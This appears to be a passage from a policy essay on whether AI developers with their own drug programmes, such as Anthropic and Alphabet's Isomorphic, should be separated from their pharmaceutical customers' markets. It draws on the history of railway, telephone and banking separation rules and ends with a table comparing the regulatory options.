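Alphabet has gone furthest in separating the businesses, by putting its drug programmes in Isomorphic. But neither Isomorphic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published rules on what Hassabis, who runs both, may pass between them. Alphabet also did not offer Isomorphic's competitors equal access to AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic also needs protections inside its own laboratories. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) lists Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson among its research partners. All three sell cancer or immunology drugs, and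 Isomorphic has its own programmes in those fields.

Large customers may have negotiated stronger protections in private, but a small biotech company cannot rely on those. None of the three developers appears to have publicly committed to an outside audit of how it separates its drug interests from its customers. Bristol Myers Squibb and Anthropic plan to expand their work together in 2027, according to 龙. Bristol Myers Squibb is probably large enough to ask for a written firewall before that expansion, and to ask Anthropic to publish it so that smaller customers can demand the same.

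## Should AI developers be kept out of their customers' markets?

A firewall or an equal-access promise leaves the developer with a reason to break it. Structural separation removes that reason by requiring the drug business to have different owners or, in weaker versions, to be a separate company. The United States has imposed such rules on railways, telephone companies and banks. Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) tells the history of all three and argues for applying the idea to dominant internet platforms. Khan was chair of the FTC when it later ordered Illumina to sell Grail.

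### Railways and coal

By 1900 a handful of railways controlled 90% of America's anthracite, a hard coal. Independent mine owners complained that the railways did not give them enough wagons. The law already forbade railways to treat customers unequally, but this had not solved the problem. In 1906 the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or had any interest in. It exempted timber because some railways existed only to carry it and might otherwise have gone bankrupt.

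Part of the cost fell on railways that had done what state governments wanted. Pennsylvania, for example, had encouraged them to buy coal land.

The railways soon found ways around the clause. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before the journey, and that it could own shares in a genuinely separate coal company. Some of the coal companies had little real independence. In 1915 the Court held that one railway and its coal company were not dealing at arm's length. The railway's vice-president was also the coal company's president, and the two shared directors and an office building. In 1920 the Court used antitrust law to break up another group, whose holding company owned both a railway and a coal business. Khan notes that some critics still doubted the clause had worked, because railways continued to dominate coal.

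Congress dropped the clause in 1995. By then lorries had competed with railways for decades, and few homes burned anthracite.

### Telephone companies and computing

In the 1960s, companies began selling data processing over telephone lines, and the telephone companies wanted to sell it too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, worried that they would give their own services better lines. After the first of three Computer Inquiries, the FCC decided in 1971 that larger telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. AT&T had to stay out altogether, because the FCC read an earlier antitrust settlement as barring it from the business.

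The FCC accepted that letting telephone companies use their spare capacity for computing might lower costs, but thought the risk of abuse mattered more. It found it harder to decide what counted as computing, since some services both processed data and carried messages. In 1980 it adopted a new distinction between "basic" transmission and "enhanced" services, and required only AT&T and GTE, the two largest companies, to keep them separate.

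Voice mail counted as an enhanced service, so AT&T could not simply add it to its network. Partly for this reason, telephone companies did not offer it widely until the late 1980s. The economist Jerry Hausman later estimated that by 1994 voice mail was worth more than $1 billion a year to American consumers.

In 1986 the FCC concluded that separation was depriving the public of too much efficiency and innovation, and replaced it with equal-access rules. A federal appeals court twice rejected the change because the FCC had not explained how the weaker rules would prevent discrimination. Interim rules nevertheless let the telephone companies offer some computing services without a separate company.

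Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) say in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that separation and equal-access rules helped internet services grow exceptionally fast. This is plausible, because early online services reached their customers through telephone lines. But computers also became far cheaper in those years, so it is hard to know how much the rules contributed.

### Banks and other businesses

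The separation of banking from commerce has lasted longest. It dates to the Bank of England's charter in 1694, and the main American law is the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. A bank that owned a copper company might refuse to lend to competing copper companies, or might lend its own company more than the company could repay. Because the government insures deposits, the public could end up paying for the bad loans.

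This rule had gaps too. The 1956 Act covered only owners of two or more banks, so by 1970 the six largest American banks had each set up a holding company with a single bank. Congress closed that gap the same year but left another open for industrial banks. Walmart applied to open an industrial bank in 2005, mainly to process its own customers' payments, and withdrew its application two years later after business groups, unions and members of Congress objected. Regulators approved an industrial bank for the payments company Square in 2020.

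Walmart's shoppers may have lost some savings on payments, but nobody knows how much the separation has cost overall. The law professor Mehrsa Baradaran has argued that letting commercial companies own banks would make the banking system safer by making it more diverse. Congress has kept the rule, probably because insured deposits need protection whether or not the bank holding them is dominant.

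The railway and telephone rules ended when customers had other choices, and drug companies can already choose between several AI suppliers. Drug companies can also protect themselves more easily than bank depositors, who rely on public insurance and seldom examine a bank's loans. A drug company can negotiate its contract, run an open-weight model or pick a supplier that owns no drugs. This makes the banking rule a weaker precedent, although even a small AI developer can misuse a customer's secrets.

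### The case for separating AI developers

Khan argues that when a company both runs a platform and competes on it, conduct rules require it to act against its own interest, so regulators have to watch it constantly, even though they know much less about its business than it does. Comcast, for instance, paid $800,000 in 2012 for breaking conditions of its merger with NBC. Khan doubts that a separate company under the same owner would be enough, because information could still pass between the two. She leans towards separate ownership, with a review every two or three years of whether separation is still needed.

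Her proposal covers only dominant platforms whose position is likely to last, and only in markets where they compete with businesses that depend on them. No AI developer is known to have such a position in drug research, so by her test the case for separating Anthropic from its drug programmes is currently weak.

Narechania and Sitaraman apply the idea to AI. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Their main proposal would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, and they suggest equal-access rules for general-purpose models. If Congress adopted their plan, Alphabet might have to choose between Google Cloud and its AI businesses, but a company that made models and sold no cloud computing could keep developing drugs. Sitaraman's later *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes the market for models as more competitive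 than those for chips and cloud computing.

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* comes closer to proposing a ban on the dual role. One of its options would keep companies that make general-purpose models out of other markets related to AI. It is unclear whether a muscular dystrophy drug that Claude helped design would belong to such a market.

The best argument for separation is that it is easier to enforce. An inspector would only need to check whether the developer owned a drug, not whether a chemist had read a customer's prompt. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue for acting early, because an industry is harder to regulate once it has grown powerful. Anthropic has no drug in human trials, so selling its programmes now would be fairly simple, whereas a sale in 2029 might disrupt a trial with patients in it. However, Congress would be imposing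 the rule before anyone had shown that a developer had misused a drug company's data.

Separation would also leave some problems unsolved. A developer with no drugs of its own could still give one drug company better access than another, which is why Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal-access rules. The developer could also sell a model that missed liver damage, as in the arthritis example.

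### What a ban could cost

Anthropic says it needs its own drug programmes to learn where research gets stuck. People at Isomorphic have had a similar experience, and its president, Max Jaderberg, called real laboratory work "humbling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*). But a developer can learn a great deal from partners. 龙 describes how Claude and BigHat's scientists reanalysed their raw data halfway through a project and changed their experiments and measures of success. At Enveda, Claude drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that usually takes people about three months. A ban would still limit what Anthropic could learn, because partners can choose not to share their failures.

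A ban would also mean fewer companies looking for drugs, which matters most for diseases that few companies work on. At the 8% success rate used earlier, a second independent programme nearly doubles the chance of an approved drug, but an eleventh raises it only from about 57% to 60%. Large drug companies together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research, by Narasimhan's figures in The Decoder, so Anthropic's absence would make little difference in cancer or obesity, though it might matter to patients with a rare disease.

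The strongest objection to a ban is therefore that some neglected diseases would go untreated. Anthropic says Claude examined 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and chose 32 for computer screening. AI can now suggest ideas for such diseases quickly, but someone still has to pay for years of laboratory work and trials, and Anthropic can afford to. However, before Anthropic bought it, Mithril had already taken its muscle disease programme as far as tests in mice with money from Atlas Venture. At least that programme might have continued without Anthropic, though nobody knows whether Atlas or anyone else would have paid for the trials.

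Congress could exempt neglected diseases, as it once exempted timber, but it would still have to define drug development. Claude already does much of the design work for customers such as Divergence Labs. Anthropic also tests new models by having them design proteins that attach to disease targets. A law that banned designing molecules could stop both the customer work and the tests.

It would be better to draw the line at ownership. A developer could design as many molecules as it liked but could not own drug patents, shares in drug companies or rights to royalties. Patent and company records would reveal most breaches. But a developer could evade the rule much as railways did by selling coal before carrying it. It could sell a molecule to a friendly company and collect its profit through an inflated price for AI services.

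### A separate company

Putting the drug business in a separate company is the mildest form of separation. The drug scientists could then use customers' data only if the AI developer transferred it to the other company, which a contract can clearly forbid. The separate company would also sponsor its own trials, so it would not hold its competitors' prompts while reviewing the safety of its drug.

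The developer has less reason to cheat if outside investors own most of the drug company, as with Illumina's early stake in Grail. In the earlier worked example, secretly using one customer's data had an expected gain of $100 million and an expected loss of $12 million. A developer that owned only 10% of the drug company would get $10 million of that gain, which is less than the expected loss. But outside investors may have conflicts of their own. Thrive Capital, which led Isomorphic's $600 million funding round in 2025, is also a major investor in OpenAI.

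Isomorphic would not meet the FCC's 1971 standard, which required separate officers, because Demis Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. His position is closer to that of the railway vice-president who also ran the coal company. DeepMind also kept the commercial use of AlphaFold 3 for Isomorphic, even though Isomorphic is a separate company.

Separation can leave injured people worse off. If a trial run by Anthropic hurt its participants, they could claim against a very rich company. If a small subsidiary ran the trial, it might go bankrupt, as TeGenero did, and courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A rule requiring separate companies should therefore require enough insurance to compensate injured participants.

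Developers may have other reasons to set up separate companies. 刘 suggests that ByteDance spun off Anew Labs partly to raise outside money for a business that takes much longer to pay off than its internet services.

### Limits on diseases and royalties

Limiting AI developers to drugs for neglected diseases reduces their motive to harm customers, with little loss to patients, but only if "neglected" is clearly defined. Rarity is a poor test because a drug for a rare disease may later find wider uses. American law gives special incentives to drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Alexion's Soliris began in 2007 as a treatment for a very rare blood disease and later won approval for other conditions. AstraZeneca bought Alexion for $39 billion in 2021.

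A better test might be whether any other company has had an active programme for the disease in the past three years. An independent body could ask drug companies in confidence, so the developer would not learn their plans. If a drug later proved useful for a common disease, the developer would have to sell the rights for that use. Anthropic could put such a limit in its customer contracts now, which would be a firmer commitment than executives' statements that it may focus on neglected diseases.

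Royalties let a developer share in a drug's success without running the research. They can also make the developer more eager to help its customers, as long as it does not favour one over another. Suppose a developer takes 2% of every customer's drug sales. If it helps one customer's asthma drug take $100 million of sales from another's, it gains $2 million on the first and loses $2 million on the second. If it takes 5% from the first customer and nothing from the second, it gains $5 million. A uniform rate is therefore much safer than separate deals, although drug companies may refuse both, as Albergotti predicts.

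### Small purchases and sector regulators

If AI developers had to report small purchases, the authorities would learn about deals like Anthropic's purchase of Mithril before they happened. The FTC found in 2021 that five large technology companies had made 616 acquisitions over ten years without having to notify it under the usual merger rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires gatekeepers to report planned purchases of digital businesses. A similar rule for AI developers could cover purchases of any company with a drug programme.

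Founders would object if authorities blocked such deals, because people invest in companies partly in the hope of selling them. Khan replies that founders could still sell to anyone except the few dominant platforms in their market. In drugs they could sell to dozens of large companies, so the loss would probably be small. But a review of purchases would not cover what a developer builds itself, such as the San Francisco Bay Area laboratory described in The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026).

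Drug regulators are better placed to deal with hidden faults in a model. The law could require a developer that sells models for drug safety work to tell customers and the FDA promptly about any serious fault it finds, so customers would not have to negotiate for such warnings. The FDA already lets ingredient makers file confidential details that drug companies can cite in their applications without seeing them. An AI developer could describe its training data to the FDA in a similar way, so that other sponsors, as well as its own drug team, could answer the agency's questions about the model.

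The FDA could also ask sponsors which AI suppliers they used and whether those suppliers owned competing drugs. Since 1999, it has required sponsors to disclose the financial interests of the doctors who run their trials. But it would be a poor judge of whether Anthropic had delayed a rival's access to Mythos, because its staff assess drugs and have little experience with disputes between competitors.

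### Comparing the options

| Option | Conflict it addresses | Can anyone detect a breach? | Main cost | Legal basis today | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and competition | All three, if the customer can bargain or leave | Rarely for data, sometimes for access | Small companies get weak protection | Contract, trade secret and antitrust law | Customers got the 30-day storage rule changed; standard terms still cap damages |
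| Firewall and equal access, with a monitor | Data and access | Often, if the monitor can see logs and computing records | Monitoring, and slower work | Voluntary, or a condition of a merger | Mixed; Live Nation and BT broke some of their obligations |
| Limit to neglected diseases | The motive behind data and access conflicts | Yes, once a programme is public | One developer fewer in common diseases | Contract | Anthropic's choice is recent and it can change it |
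| Royalties at one rate | The motive to favour one customer | Yes, if an auditor can read the contracts | Drug companies may refuse | Contract | Untested among the leading developers |
| Separate company | Data, and some of the sponsor's conflicts | Ownership is visible, but shared information is not | Slower learning; too little money for injured people | Allowed, but no general duty | Isomorphic alone could use AlphaFold 3 commercially; some railways' coal companies were separate only on paper |
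| Review of small purchases | Data and access, before a deal | Usually, because deals leave records | Delays for start-ups | The FTC can challenge small deals, but often nobody has to report them | The FTC made Illumina defend a deal for a company with no revenue |
| Duty enforced by sector regulators | Liability, mainly | Partly, through inspections and staff reports | Paperwork, and possible false alarms | Mostly needs new law; exists in part for finance | Too early to judge for AI developers |
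| Separate ownership | Data, and favouring its own drug team | Yes, in most cases | Lost drug programmes and learning | New law, or a court order after an antitrust case | Lasting in banking; railways evaded it; the FCC gave it up |

Khan suggested that the FTC could also impose separation through its own rules. That became less likely in 2024, when a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most non-compete agreements for workers and held that the agency had no power to make such general competition rules.

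Relying on contracts and competition makes most sense while drug companies can easily switch AI suppliers and at least one leading supplier has no commercial stake in drugs. OpenAI is currently such a supplier. If it took a large royalty or bought a drug company, requiring monitored firewalls and equal access would become more urgent, especially if customers kept sending their best work to suppliers that competed with them.

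Limiting a developer to a list of diseases would be most useful if other drug companies confirmed that they had no plans for those diseases. Uniform royalties would be attractive if developers could persuade competing customers to accept the same terms. A separate company would be worthwhile if leaks were the main danger and the two businesses had different chief executives. Reviewing small purchases would matter most if developers kept buying programmes, as Anthropic did with Mithril, instead of starting their own. If a known model fault reached a clinical trial without a warning, that would be a strong reason to give the FDA new powers.

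Requiring separate ownership would need the most evidence. It would be justified if one developer stayed well ahead for several years, drug companies could not manage without its models, and an investigation found that it had used their data despite a monitored firewall. None of this has happened, so a general ban now would give up some real chances of new treatments to prevent a harm that nobody has yet shown. Even if these conditions were met, Congress should exempt diseases that no other company is willing to work on, since a ban there would protect no competitor.
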